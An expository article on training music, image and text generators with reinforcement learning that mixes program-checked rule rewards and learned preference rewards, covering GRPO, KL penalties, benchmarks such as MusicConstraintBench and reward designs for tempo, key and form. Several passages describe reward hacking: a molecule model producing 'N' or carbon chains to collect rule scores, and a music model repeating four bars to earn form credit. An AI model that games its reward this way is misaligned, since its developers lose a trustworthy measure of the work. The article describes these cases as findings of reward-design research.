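# Training generative models on checkable rules and learned preferences together

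## Two kinds of reward and why they are used together

Generative models for music, text and images usually learn first by imitating examples. Developers then often adjust them with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, receives a numerical score (a reward) for each, and shifts towards the outputs that scored well. The reward can come from a program that checks a stated rule or from a second model that has learned to predict which outputs people prefer. Ordinary requests tend to call for both kinds of reward.

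A person might ask a music generator for "chillwave, 120 BPM, D major, dreamy". Software can estimate the finished track's tempo and key and compare them with the request. Only listeners can judge whether the track is chillwave or sounds dreamy, and they may disagree. *VIBE* (Bhosale, Lokegaonkar and colleagues, 2026) divides musical instructions in the same way, grouping tempo with key and genre with mood. Text requests can also mix the two kinds, as when someone wants a helpful answer in exactly five sentences and a program can check only the sentence count.

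### Why imitation does not penalise a broken instruction

In imitation training, a model is trained on many pieces of music paired with captions. If it generates one note at a time, maximum-likelihood training raises the probability it assigns to the note that came next in the real piece. A diffusion or flow-matching model instead turns random noise into sound step by step, and training reduces the squared distance between the direction it predicts at each step and the direction that fits the real recording. In both cases the loss, the number that training reduces, measures how far the model's predictions are from the example data.

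Captions teach the model some link between words and tempo, because knowing that a piece runs at 120 BPM makes its next beat easier to predict. But the loss doesn't compare the tempo of a finished track with the number in the prompt, and it penalizes an error that breaks the instruction no more than an equally large error in a detail the prompt didn't specify.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) argued that when a model learns to imitate text, maximum likelihood does not distinguish important errors, such as made-up facts, from unimportant ones, such as picking a different synonym. They also pointed out that a model in use continues from its own output, which can drift away from the material it trained on. This matters for properties of a whole piece, such as its key. During training, a note-by-note model always continues a real melody already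 in D major, so it gets no practice at recovering from its own wrong notes.

### Policies, rollouts and verifiers

Reinforcement learning scores the model's own outputs. The *policy* is the generative model, which gives each possible output $y$ a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ for a prompt $x$. A *rollout* is one complete output sampled from the policy during training, such as a thirty-second clip. Training consists of sampling rollouts, assigning each a reward, and adjusting the policy's parameters to make high-reward rollouts more probable. Nobody has to supply a perfect example. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted a method for tasks where people can recognise the right behaviour but can't demonstrate it. They worked with simulated robots and Atari games.

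A *verifier* is a program that checks whether an output satisfies a stated constraint. A *verifiable reward* is a training score that comes from a verifier or a signal measurement, with no learned judgement of quality. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" and used the simplest form of it, for mathematics problems with known answers and for instructions that software can check:

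$$R(x,y) = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if the output passes the check} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\alpha$ is a fixed positive number. A verifiable reward can also be graded, so that a track at 118 BPM earns more than one at 90 when the request was for 120.

The *pass rate* is the share of outputs that satisfy a given constraint according to the verifier. The *all-satisfied rate* is the share that satisfy every constraint in their prompt, and it can be much lower. For example, a generator that gets the tempo right 90% of the time and the key right 90% of the time gets both right only 81% of the time if the errors are independent.

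### Learned rewards and the Bradley–Terry model

A *learned reward* comes from a model fitted to human preferences, or from a general model prompted to act as a judge. A fitted model is usually trained on pairwise choices, in which a listener hears two clips for the same prompt and picks one. An alternative is to ask for marks out of ten, but Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found in early experiments that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained numbers.

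Researchers turn the choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every output has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of a person preferring output $A$ to output $B$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_A \succ y_B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_A)}}{e^{r(x,y_A)} + e^{r(x,y_B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_A) - r(x,y_B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

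Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this with Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' points predicts how often one beats the other.

The score itself comes from a neural network. Stiennon and colleagues took a language model that had already learned to summarise and added a new output layer that gives a single number. Training then minimises, over all the comparisons people made,

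$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

which is large when the network has scored the rejected output well above the chosen one. Christiano and colleagues added an allowance for human error. They assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, since people slip even when one option is far better than the other.

The scores from a learned reward model are relative. Adding 5 to every score for a prompt leaves every predicted choice unchanged, so the comparison data do not determine where zero lies. For this reason *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, advises testing a reward model on comparisons it has not seen and on the behaviour it produces, and warns against treating its raw score as an absolute value. Stiennon and colleagues set zero by convention at the average score of the reference summaries in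 their data. Because a learned score of 1 has no fixed meaning, unlike a pass from a verifier, a designer who adds the two rewards together has to choose how much weight to give each.

### The KL penalty

A policy that pursues a learned reward without restraint can wander into outputs unlike anything the reward model saw in training, where its scores mean little. This is one route to *reward hacking*: raising the measured reward in ways that do not serve what its designers wanted to measure. The usual brake is a *KL penalty*, a cost for moving the policy's output distribution away from that of a reference model, which is normally the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. Ziegler and colleagues write the penalised reward as

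$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

where $\rho$ is the reference model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made an output ten times as likely as it was under $\rho$, that output loses about $2.3\beta$. The average of the log-ratio over the policy's outputs is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two distributions differ, and it gives the penalty its name.

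The penalty also keeps outputs varied. In Ziegler and colleagues' experiments on writing style, the human judges assessed only style, and the penalty was also meant to keep the text coherent and on topic.

### Group normalisation, GRPO and DiffusionNFT

A reward of 0.6 may be excellent for a difficult prompt and poor for an easy one. *Group normalisation* deals with this by sampling several rollouts for the same prompt and scoring each against the others. For a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$, the normalised reward of rollout $i$ is

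$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Suppose two of eight clips pass a tempo check and earn 1, while the other six earn 0. Subtracting the mean (0.25) and dividing by the standard deviation (about 0.43) gives each passing clip +1.73 and each failing clip −0.58. Training makes clips like the passing ones more likely and those like the failing ones less likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the group provides no training signal.

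Dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to groups with little variation. A passing rollout gets +1 when half of its group passes, but about +7.9 when only one rollout in 64 passes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, treats this as a bias and reports a proposal to drop the division. Without the division, however, prompts on which the model almost always fails count for less, and a rare success on such a prompt may be the most useful signal available.

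Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning, uses the normalised rewards to raise or lower the probability of every token in a rollout. It limits the size of each step and includes a KL penalty in the loss. The older method, proximal policy optimisation, predicts the expected reward with a separate network that is typically about as large as the policy itself, and GRPO replaces this network with the group mean. *DeepSeekMath* used scores from a learned reward model as the rewards, while *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) presents the same formula with pass-or-fail results from a verifier.

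GRPO requires the probability of each output under the policy, which cannot be computed exactly for diffusion models. *DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by adding rewards to ordinary diffusion training. It subtracts the group mean from each reward, then scales and clips the result to a number $r$ between 0 and 1. Each sample counts with weight $r$ as an example to move towards and with weight $1-r$ as an example to move away from.

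### A reward for compliance is not a constraint

A *hard constraint* is a pass-or-fail requirement, and higher quality cannot make up for failing it. A simple sum of rewards does not enforce this. Suppose a clip in the requested key scores 1 for key and 0.5 for musicality, while a clip in the wrong key scores 0 for key and 1.8 for musicality. The second clip has the higher total, so training moves the policy towards it. Designers can prevent this with a *gate*, a condition that sets the whole reward to zero, or withholds part of it, when a check fails.

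Even with a gate, a reward only makes compliance more likely, because the trained policy still samples its outputs and the update doesn't reduce the probability of a wrong one to exactly zero. The training signal also weakens as the model improves. At a pass rate of 99%, a group of eight rollouts has a 92% chance of containing no failures. If the verifier supplies the only reward, group normalisation then gives every rollout in that group an advantage of zero.

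Early computer music systems applied their rules outside the generator. For the *Illiac Suite* of 1957, random processes proposed material and rules filtered it (Briot, Hadjeres and Pachet, 2017, *Deep Learning Techniques for Music Generation*). A strict filter removes everything that fails its checks, but the generator does not learn from the rejections.

### From music-theory rules to preference models

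*Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016), whose code is called RL Tuner, was an early attempt to combine rules and learned knowledge in a single training reward. The team first trained a small recurrent network on melodies from 30,000 songs until it predicted the next note with 92% accuracy. But when the same network composed on its own, 63.3% of its notes belonged to excessively repeated runs.

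They then kept a frozen copy of the network as a scorer and trained another copy with reinforcement learning. In the simplest of their three variants, the reward for each note was

$$r(s,a) = \log p(a \mid s) + \frac{r_T(a,s)}{c}$$

Here $s$ is the melody so far, $a$ is the next note, and $p(a \mid s)$ is the probability the frozen network gives that note. The term $r_T$ scores the note against rules that drew on a composition textbook: stay in key, start on the tonic (the home note of the key), resolve large leaps, play motifs and repeat them, and avoid repeating a note too often. The constant $c$ sets the balance, and the reported results use $c = 0.5$, which doubles the weight of the rules.

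Jaques and colleagues compared 100,000 melodies from each model. With the simplest variant, excessively repeated notes fell from 63.3% to 0.0%, and the share of notes in a motif rose from 5.9% to 75.7%. Results on other rules were weaker. Only 28.8% of melodies began on the tonic, up from 0.9%, even though a program can check the opening note with certainty. Notes outside the key became slightly more common, rising from 0.1% to 1.0%. The team links the size of each gain to the size of its reward. The model lost 100 points for an excessively repeated note but earned only 3 for a melody with a unique highest or lowest note.

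The rules alone were not enough either. A version trained only on $r_T$ chose notes to which the frozen network gave an average log-probability of −3.65, or a probability of about 0.026. Random choice among the 38 available actions would produce the same result, so the model had lost almost everything it had learned from real songs. In 192 ratings of melody pairs, listeners preferred all three variants that combined the rewards to the original network. They did not hear the rules-only version, so the study doesn't show how much the learned term added to their enjoyment.

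The rule scores could also be exploited. In a second experiment, on generating drug-like molecules, the model got reward by repeatedly producing the one-letter molecule "N" or long carbon chains, and the team had to add penalties to stop it.

The learned term in *Sequence Tutor* was data likelihood, not human preference. It measures how typical a note is of the training songs, according to the frozen network, and listeners gave their opinions only after training. The term also reproduces the network's faults. A network that repeats notes too often gives repeated notes high probability, so $\log p$ rewarded the same habit that the 100-point penalty had to suppress. In the two variants that also subtract the new policy's log-probability, the learned term amounts to a KL penalty with the frozen network as reference. *Bach2Bach* (Kotecha, 2018) applied the same mixture of rules and note probabilities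 to music with several simultaneous voices.

Ziegler and colleagues kept the KL penalty from this line of work but replaced the music-theory rules with a reward model fitted to human choices, so the reward contained no programmed check. After tuning on 5,000 human comparisons, the model wrote continuations of a text that people preferred to the original model's 86% of the time.

Zheng and colleagues trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with both kinds of reward. They used two rule-based rewards, GenEval for the requested composition of objects and a text-recognition score for the requested lettering. They also used three model-based rewards, including PickScore, which was trained on people's choices between images. They compared the result with earlier versions of the same generator, each trained on a single reward.

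| Reward in training | GenEval | Lettering | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.63 | 0.59 | 22.34 |
| GenEval only | 0.95 | 0.66 | 22.51 |
| Lettering only | 0.66 | 0.92 | 22.41 |
| PickScore only | 0.54 | 0.68 | 23.50 |
| Five rewards, in stages | 0.94 | 0.91 | 23.80 |

The five-reward model also used a different training algorithm from the single-reward models, so its scores do not isolate the effect of mixing rewards. Among the single-reward models, training on PickScore alone raised PickScore, but the images matched the requested composition less often than before training. Training on either rule alone barely changed PickScore.

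## How often generators break checkable instructions

Before any reward training, the image generator in Zheng and colleagues' experiments often got the requested composition or lettering wrong. A program can count failures more finely in written music, because it can read every note exactly instead of estimating it from sound. Liu and Tang (2026) relied on this in *Do Language Models Need Music Supervision?* to build MusicConstraintBench, a set of 2,180 requests for short tunes, each with one to four rules that a program can check.

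### How MusicConstraintBench builds and scores an item

The tunes are single melodies in ABC notation, a plain-text format in which letters stand for notes and digits for their lengths, so a language model can write a tune as it writes a sentence. For each item, a sampler picks one to four of eight constraint families, chooses a value for each, and inserts the matching sentences into a fixed prompt. One item requires 3/4 time, exactly eight bars, E as the last note, and only eighth and quarter notes. Every prompt also includes format rules, such as no chords and no repeat signs.

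An initial check rejects any output that the music21 software library can't parse, that contains chords or repeat signs, or that has fewer than eight notes or four bars. A verifier then checks each requested rule. In the item above, the metre verifier adds up the note lengths in every bar. A bar written `B2 B2 AG` passes because its notes last 2, 2, 1 and 1 eighths, which add up to the six eighths that 3/4 time requires. The item counts as solved only if the output passes the initial check and every verifier, so a single short bar fails the item. The benchmark's score is therefore an all-satisfied rate.

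Liu and Tang tested six models zero-shot (without any training on the task) and took one output per item. The mixed suite in the table is a 300-item subset covering all eight families.

| Model | Passes the gate (mixed suite) | Meets every rule (mixed suite) | Meets every rule (all 2,180 items) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.513 | 0.160 | 0.068 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.367 | 0.123 | 0.064 |
| ChatMusician-7B | 0.693 | 0.160 | 0.084 |
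| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.970 | 0.380 | 0.197 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.973 | 0.363 | 0.204 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 0.577 | 0.367 | 0.215 |

The best model solved only about one item in five. Most of these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Llama-3.1-70B and ChatMusician date from 2024, and the Qwen3 family dates from 2025. The newest is MiniMax-M3, which Liu and Tang queried in August 2026. They did not test the leading proprietary models, so the table includes no failure rate for the current frontier.

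Writing valid notation was a separate skill from following the rules. Llama-3.1-70B passed the gate on 97% of the mixed items but met every rule on only 38%. MiniMax-M3 passed much less often, but about 64% of its outputs that passed met every rule, compared with 39% for Llama. Most of MiniMax-M3's rejected outputs were readable music that failed the gate's other conditions, since a looser test that requires only four parseable notes accepted 2,143 of its 2,180 outputs.

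A model can reproduce patterns from its training data even when the prompt forbids them. ChatMusician, a model specialised in music, was trained on collections of ABC tunes, where repeat signs are common. It wrote repeat signs in response to most prompts that asked for a particular form, although those prompts forbade them. It solved none of the 120 items in the suite devoted to form.

### Which rules fail most often

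Liu and Tang also counted how often each model satisfied each family of rules, over all the items that requested it.

| Family | Requirement | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3.1-70B | MiniMax-M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last note | Ends on the named note | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.460 |
| Key | In the named major or minor key | 0.767 | 0.719 | 0.468 |
| Range | Every note within the stated limits | 0.628 | 0.671 | 0.456 |
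| Rhythm | Only the listed note lengths, no rests | 0.585 | 0.608 | 0.250 |
| Leap | No jump larger than the stated interval | 0.574 | 0.640 | 0.452 |
| Metre | Every bar adds up to the time signature | 0.219 | 0.234 | 0.248 |
| Length | The exact number of bars | 0.148 | 0.097 | 0.281 |
| Form | Sixteen bars in a pattern such as AABA | 0.150 | 0.117 | 0.030 |

An output that fails the gate counts as a failure for every family in its prompt, which lowers the whole MiniMax-M3 column. The other two models usually get the key and the last note right but usually fail on metre, length and form.

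The three weak families all require counting. A model can end on E by getting one note right, but to keep a tune in 3/4 it has to count the beats in every bar. On one four-constraint item, Llama filled only half of each 3/4 bar. Form also requires copying. In an AABA tune, the three A sections must match note for note, each must last exactly four bars, and the B section must differ.

A larger model helps much less with these families than with the others. Qwen3-4B satisfied the musical key constraint on 24.2% of the items that requested it, and Qwen3-32B on 76.7%, but the rate for form rose only from 5.7% to 15.0%. The highest metre score among untrained models was ChatMusician's 0.378.

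Llama met all the rules less often when they used unusual values. On a suite that combines two or three rules with common values, such as 4/4 time and 16 bars, it met every rule on 30.0% of items. On 329 items that also combine two or three rules, but take their values from a list that includes 5/4 time and 24 bars, it met every rule on 6.7%. Some of the unusual values are also stricter, such as a melody that never moves by more than two semitones, so unfamiliarity is not the only possible cause.

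Wording and language also affect how often a model satisfies every rule. When Liu and Tang rephrased 400 items without changing any rule, the all-satisfied rate of Qwen3-4B fell from 16.3% to 11.3%. When they translated the mixed suite into Chinese, it fell from 16.0% to 1.3%.

### How failures compound

Llama satisfied 0.630 of the one-constraint items but only 0.044 of the four-constraint items. If it satisfied each constraint independently with probability 0.630, the four-constraint rate would be $0.630^4$, or about 0.16. The same calculation gives mixed results for the other models.

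| Model | One constraint | Four constraints, predicted from independence | Four constraints, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.630 | 0.158 | 0.044 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.559 | 0.098 | 0.083 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 0.486 | 0.056 | 0.089 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.243 | 0.003 | 0.016 |

Only Llama falls far below the prediction. The comparison is too rough to show that the rules interfere with one another for Llama, so that following the key makes it miss the metre. The one-constraint and four-constraint items contain different mixtures of families. Of the 354 one-constraint items, 54 come from the suite on form, and 500 of the 700 four-constraint items come from a suite with its own mixture. The main one-constraint suite also has only 39 distinct prompts among its 200 items.

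Even when no rule interferes with another, a model can pass fewer four-constraint items than its one-constraint pass rate would suggest. If the eight families are equally common, a model that always obeys five of them and always breaks the other three passes 62.5% of one-constraint items. If passing each constraint were independent, it would pass $0.625^4$, or about 15%, of four-constraint items. But only 5 of the 70 possible sets of four families exclude all three that the model breaks, so it passes about 7%.

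Llama's results resemble this pattern. The benchmark never requests length and form together, which leaves 55 possible sets of four families. Multiplying Llama's family rates within each set and averaging the products gives about 0.05, close to the measured 0.044. So the three families that it nearly always fails are enough to explain its steep fall. But the calculation can't rule out interference, because most of the family rates come from items with several rules and would already reflect any interference between them.

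Failures can also coincide, which pushes the measured rate above the prediction. An output that fails the gate fails all four rules at once. When a model often fails the gate, as MiniMax-M3 and Qwen3-4B do, fewer of its remaining outputs fail than if errors were independent.

### Tempo, key and beat in generated audio

Software can only estimate whether generated audio follows an instruction. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Based Optimization for Text-to-Music Generation*, tested ACE-Step v1, an older open model from 2025, before training it. They generated 15-second clips for 1,024 prompts that requested a tempo and another 1,024 that requested a key.

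The clips matched the requested key 4.3% of the time in one measurement and 4.5% in another. Picking one of the 24 major and minor keys at random would succeed 4.2% of the time, so the instruction had practically no effect.

Wang and colleagues report an average score for tempo, not a pass rate. A clip scores 1 if its estimated tempo is within 5 BPM of the request. Beyond that, the score decays exponentially, reaching 0.5 at an error of about 17 BPM. The untrained model averaged 0.268 and 0.277 in two measurements. At most about 28% of the clips can have been within 5 BPM, since each of those scores 1. If all the clips had missed by the same amount, the error would have been roughly 28 BPM.

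Two choices may make the model look worse than it would in ordinary use. The score gives no credit when the estimated tempo is half or double the requested one, though tempo software often makes this error and Bhosale and colleagues accept such estimates in their own tempo reward. The experiments also used a guidance scale of 1.0, at which guidance, a sampling technique that strengthens the influence of the prompt, has no effect.

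Newer systems do much better on key. *Beyond Prompted Agreement* (Wang, 2026) tested ACE-Step 1.5, Stable Audio 3 Medium and LeVo2 on key and on the number of beats in a bar. For each musical setting, every system generated three clips from the same random seed, one with no instruction about the attribute, to show what the system does by default, and one for each of two different targets.

| System | Requested key | Three beats: by default | Three beats: on request | Four beats: by default | Four beats: on request |
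|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE-Step 1.5 | 66.7% | 1.6% | 26.6% | 81.3% | 85.9% |
| Stable Audio 3 | 67.4% | 1.6% | 48.4% | 96.9% | 56.3% |
| LeVo2 | 5.5% | 4.7% | 3.1% | 89.1% | 87.5% |

Two of the three systems produced the exact target key about two thirds of the time, although that key appeared in only 3% to 6% of their clips by default. Progress alone does not explain the gap between ACE-Step v1 and ACE-Step 1.5, because the newer clips were 30 seconds long and ACE-Step 1.5 received the key through a dedicated input field. Both studies used the same key detector, S-KEY, which makes mistakes. It agreed with a clear majority of expert listeners on about 80% of generated clips.

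The beat results show why a pass rate needs a baseline. LeVo2 produced four beats in 87.5% of the clips where the prompt requested four, but also in about 91% of the clips where the prompt requested three. Its score comes almost entirely from producing four beats regardless of the prompt, and four is the more common request.

Stable Audio 3 produced four beats in 96.9% of clips without any instruction, but a request for "4/4 time signature" reduced this to 56.3%. Of the clips that changed, 16 moved to three beats and ten to some other grouping. Wang then replaced the fraction with phrases such as "four beats per bar" in 16 of the settings. Success on four beats rose from 47.9% to between 81% and 85%, but success on three beats fell from 41.7% to zero. With the new wording, the system tended to produce four beats regardless of the number in the prompt.

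### Checkable instructions in text

Two benchmarks, IFEval and IFBench, apply the same idea to written answers. IFEval covers rules about length, required keywords and output format. IFBench covers a wider range of rules, such as including exactly five numbers. It adds one or more of these rules to an ordinary request, and a program checks only whether the answer follows them.

Small models break most of these instructions. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) tested three models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, two of them both with and without a reasoning mode. The five configurations averaged 27.0% on IFBench before reinforcement learning on constraints. Liu and Tang got similar scores on IFBench's 300 test prompts, using the stricter of its two official checkers. Qwen3-4B scored 32.0%, and Qwen3-8B scored 25.7%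 with reasoning switched off.

Qwen3-4B failed two out of three prompts whose rules a short program can check, but general weakness does not explain these failures. It answered 93.9% of the questions correctly on GSM8K, a test of multi-step word problems in school mathematics, and 83.9% on MMLU-Redux, which covers many academic subjects.

Results for models of this size do not carry over to the strongest systems of 2026. Yoon and colleagues also compared frontier models on IFBench and found that compliance varied substantially. Models that scored higher tended to give poorer answers to the underlying request.

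## Turning a rule into a reward

A verifier's verdict can serve as a reward, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If an untrained model rarely passes, nearly all its outputs score 0, and the reward provides little training signal. A designer can instead use a score that rises as the output gets closer to the request, but then some outputs that break the rule also get some reward.

### Scoring a tempo

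Bhosale and colleagues trained VIBE, a model that generates background music for videos, partly on rewards for tempo and key. Their tempo reward first parses the instruction into an exact number (120 BPM), a range, or a word such as "slow", which stands for a range. Software then estimates the tempo $\hat b$ of the generated clip. For an exact target $b^*$, the reward follows a bell curve:

$$r_{\text{tempo}} = \exp\left(-\frac{(\hat b - b^*)^2}{2\sigma_b^2}\right)$$

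It equals 1 at the requested tempo, and $\sigma_b$ sets how quickly it falls on either side. For a range from $b_{\text{lo}}$ to $b_{\text{hi}}$, the reward depends on how far the estimate lies outside the range:

$$r_{\text{tempo}} = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{e}{\delta}\right), \qquad e = \max(b_{\text{lo}} - \hat b,\ \hat b - b_{\text{hi}},\ 0)$$

On a graph, the reward is a trapezoid that stays at 1 inside the requested range and falls linearly to 0 at a distance $\delta$ outside it. If the request is for 100 to 120 BPM and $\delta$ is 10 BPM, a clip at 125 BPM gets a reward of 0.5.

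To allow for estimates at half or double the true tempo, Bhosale and colleagues compute the reward for $\hat b$, $2\hat b$ and $\hat b/2$ and keep the highest value. This also means that a clip that really plays at double the requested tempo is not penalized. If "slow" meant 60 to 80 BPM and "fast" meant 120 to 160, clips at 70 and 140 BPM would both get full reward for either word. In one of VIBE's published failures, the prompt specified slow ambient music at 69.8 BPM and the clip measured 133.9. Half of that is about 67, so a clip with the same measurement during training would have received most of the tempo reward.

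Wang and colleagues trained ACE-Step v1 on the same tempo score that they used to test it. They trim silence from the ends of the clip, count the beats with a beat tracker, and divide by the clip's length to get beats per minute. The reward is

$$r_{\text{tempo}} = \exp\big(-\lambda \max(0,\ |\hat b - b^*| - 5)\big), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\ln 1000}{120} \approx 0.058$$

The table compares this plateau and its exponential tail with a bell curve whose width $\sigma_b$ is 10 BPM, a value picked for illustration.

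| Tempo error (BPM) | Bell curve, $\sigma_b = 10$ | Plateau with tails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| 30 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| 60 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

The plateau suits tempo estimates made by counting beats. In a 15-second clip, miscounting by one beat changes the estimate by 4 BPM, which is too little to lower the reward for a well-timed clip.

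The long tail helps a model that starts far from the target. When a clip's error shrinks from 40 to 30 BPM, the tailed reward rises by 0.10, while the bell curve in the table rises by only 0.01. The drawback is that moderate errors still receive high rewards, such as 0.75 for a clip that misses by 10 BPM. With this reward, the average tempo score of ACE-Step v1 rose from 0.268 to 0.555 in 40 updates, then fell to 0.500 by update 60.

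### Scoring a key

Keys can't be ranked on a single numeric scale, as tempos can in beats per minute, so a graded reward for key needs a definition of closeness. Bhosale and colleagues use the circle of fifths, which arranges the twelve home notes so that each is a fifth (seven semitones) above the one before: F, C, G, D, A, E, B and so on back to F. Neighbouring major keys on the circle share six of their seven notes.

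Software detects the key of the clip and counts the steps around the circle to the requested key. It adds one more step if one key is major and the other minor. With $\Delta$ as the total, the circle-of-fifths reward is

$$r_{\text{CoF}} = s \cdot \exp\left(-\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma_k^2}\right), \qquad \sigma_k = 2$$

where $s$ is the key detector's confidence, between 0 and 1. At full confidence, a key one fifth away earns $\exp(-1/8)$, or about 0.88.

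Because this term fails when the detector fails, Bhosale and colleagues add a second one that bypasses the detector. It measures how much energy the clip has in each of the twelve pitch classes (all the Cs together, all the C sharps together, and so on). It then correlates those twelve numbers with a Krumhansl–Schmuckler profile, which records how well each note fits the requested key according to listening experiments. The correlation $\rho$ runs from −1 to 1, and the final key reward is the average of the two terms:

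$$r_{\text{KS}} = \frac{\rho + 1}{2}, \qquad r_{\text{key}} = \frac{r_{\text{CoF}} + r_{\text{KS}}}{2}$$

The table gives the rewards for a request in F major, assuming that the detector is fully confident and that the clip's pitch content exactly matches the standard major-key profile for its key. The last column shows Wang and colleagues' stricter rule, which gives 1 if the home note and mode both match the request and 0 otherwise.

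| Key of the clip | Steps from F major | Circle of fifths | Profile | Average | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F major | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| C major | 1 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0 |
| G major | 2 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0 |
| D major | 3 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0 |
| A major | 4 | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0 |
| E major | 5 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0 |
| B major | 6 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0 |

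A graded "hard" reward can therefore be high even when the output breaks the constraint. Bhosale and colleagues call tempo and key "hard verifiable" attributes because software can measure them, but their reward does not treat the key as a hard constraint. C major in place of F major scores 0.84, although someone who needs a backing track in F can't use it. E major scores low because it shares only two notes with F major, even though its home note is just a semitone below F. VIBE made this error on a request for a trance track in F major.

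The confidence factor can even make a clip in the wrong key score higher than one in the correct key. On the circle-of-fifths term, a clip in the correct key scores only 0.40 if the detector's confidence is 0.4, while a clip unmistakably in the neighbouring key scores 0.88. The profile term gives 0.5 even when the correlation is zero. A clip with no discernible key, at zero confidence and zero correlation, would therefore average 0.25 across the two terms, more than a clip clearly in E major.

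Exact match gives every wrong key a reward of zero, however close it is to the right one. It also gives no signal when every clip in a group is wrong. ACE-Step v1 began with an accuracy of 4.3%. If every clip had that probability of being correct, a group of 24, the size Wang and colleagues used, would contain no correct clip 35% of the time, and a group of eight would contain none 70% of the time. Even so, training on exact match raised accuracy to 12.6%, about three times the chance rate.

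VIBE followed key and tempo instructions more accurately than Video-Robin, an earlier model by many of the same researchers. But VIBE also had a different architecture and several other rewards, so these results can't show which reward for musical key works better in training.

### Partial credit for several rules

Liu and Tang tested binary and graded rewards on the same model, with the same prompts and number of updates. Their method, MusicRLVR, trains a language model to write tunes that satisfy the rules in MusicConstraintBench. The binary version uses the benchmark's own pass-or-fail verdict as the reward. The graded version keeps the benchmark's initial gate but gives partial credit. For a prompt with $k$ rules,

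$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the gate rejects the output} \\[4pt] 0.7 \times \dfrac{1}{k}\displaystyle\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i + 0.3 \times A & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $s_i$ is the credit for rule $i$, and $A$ is 1 if the tune satisfies every rule and 0 if it doesn't.

For seven of the eight rule families, $s_i$ is either 1 or 0. With four such rules, a tune that meets three earns $0.7 \times 0.75 = 0.525$, and a tune that meets all four earns $0.7 + 0.3 = 1$. Each of the first three rules a tune meets adds 0.175, while the fourth adds 0.475 because it also triggers the all-satisfied bonus.

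The gate prevents fragments of music from earning partial credit. Without it, a few notes in the right key and pitch range could score 0.35 on a four-rule prompt.

MusicRLVR bases its reward on how many rules a tune meets, while VIBE scores how close a clip comes to meeting a single rule. MusicRLVR gives no key credit to a tune in a neighbouring key, but it does accept the relative key, such as D minor for F major, if the requested key is in the tune's header.

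Form is the exception, because a tune can get most of a sixteen-bar pattern right. Its credit is

$$s_{\text{form}} = 0.7\,\bar e + 0.3\,c$$

where $\bar e$ is the share of bars that match where the pattern requires repetition, and $c$ is 1 if the sections that should differ do differ. In an AABA tune, eight bars have to match, four in each repeat of the A section. If one bar is wrong and the B section is new, the credit is $0.7 \times 7/8 + 0.3$, or about 0.91. A tune that also meets three other rules then earns about 0.68 in total, not 0.525.

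This formula also rewards a model for playing the same four bars four times, which satisfies every repetition requirement but provides no contrasting section. Such a tune breaks the form, yet it receives $0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.49$ on a prompt that asks only for form. In a separate set of runs on a model that had first learned from Irish tunes, Liu and Tang counted 15 such tunes among 120 outputs with the weights above. When they split the reward equally between average credit and bonus, the count rose to 65, and without the bonus it was 74.

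### Groups with no learning signal

Partial credit also gives GRPO fewer groups in which every rollout earns the same reward. Over the first 50 updates, such groups made up 55% of the total with the binary reward and 31% with the graded reward.

Suppose all eight tunes in a group fail a four-rule prompt, but four of them meet three rules and the other four meet two. The binary reward is zero for all eight. The graded reward is 0.525 for the tunes that meet three rules and 0.35 for those that meet two, so training moves the model towards the tunes that meet three.

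The bonus does its work in groups that contain a complete success. Suppose one tune meets all four rules, four meet three, and three meet two. Dividing by the sample standard deviation, as Liu and Tang do, gives these advantages:

| Rules met | Tunes | Binary reward | Average credit only | Credit plus bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | +2.47 | +1.77 | +2.26 |
| 3 | 4 | −0.35 | +0.35 | +0.03 |
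| 2 | 3 | −0.35 | −1.06 | −0.79 |

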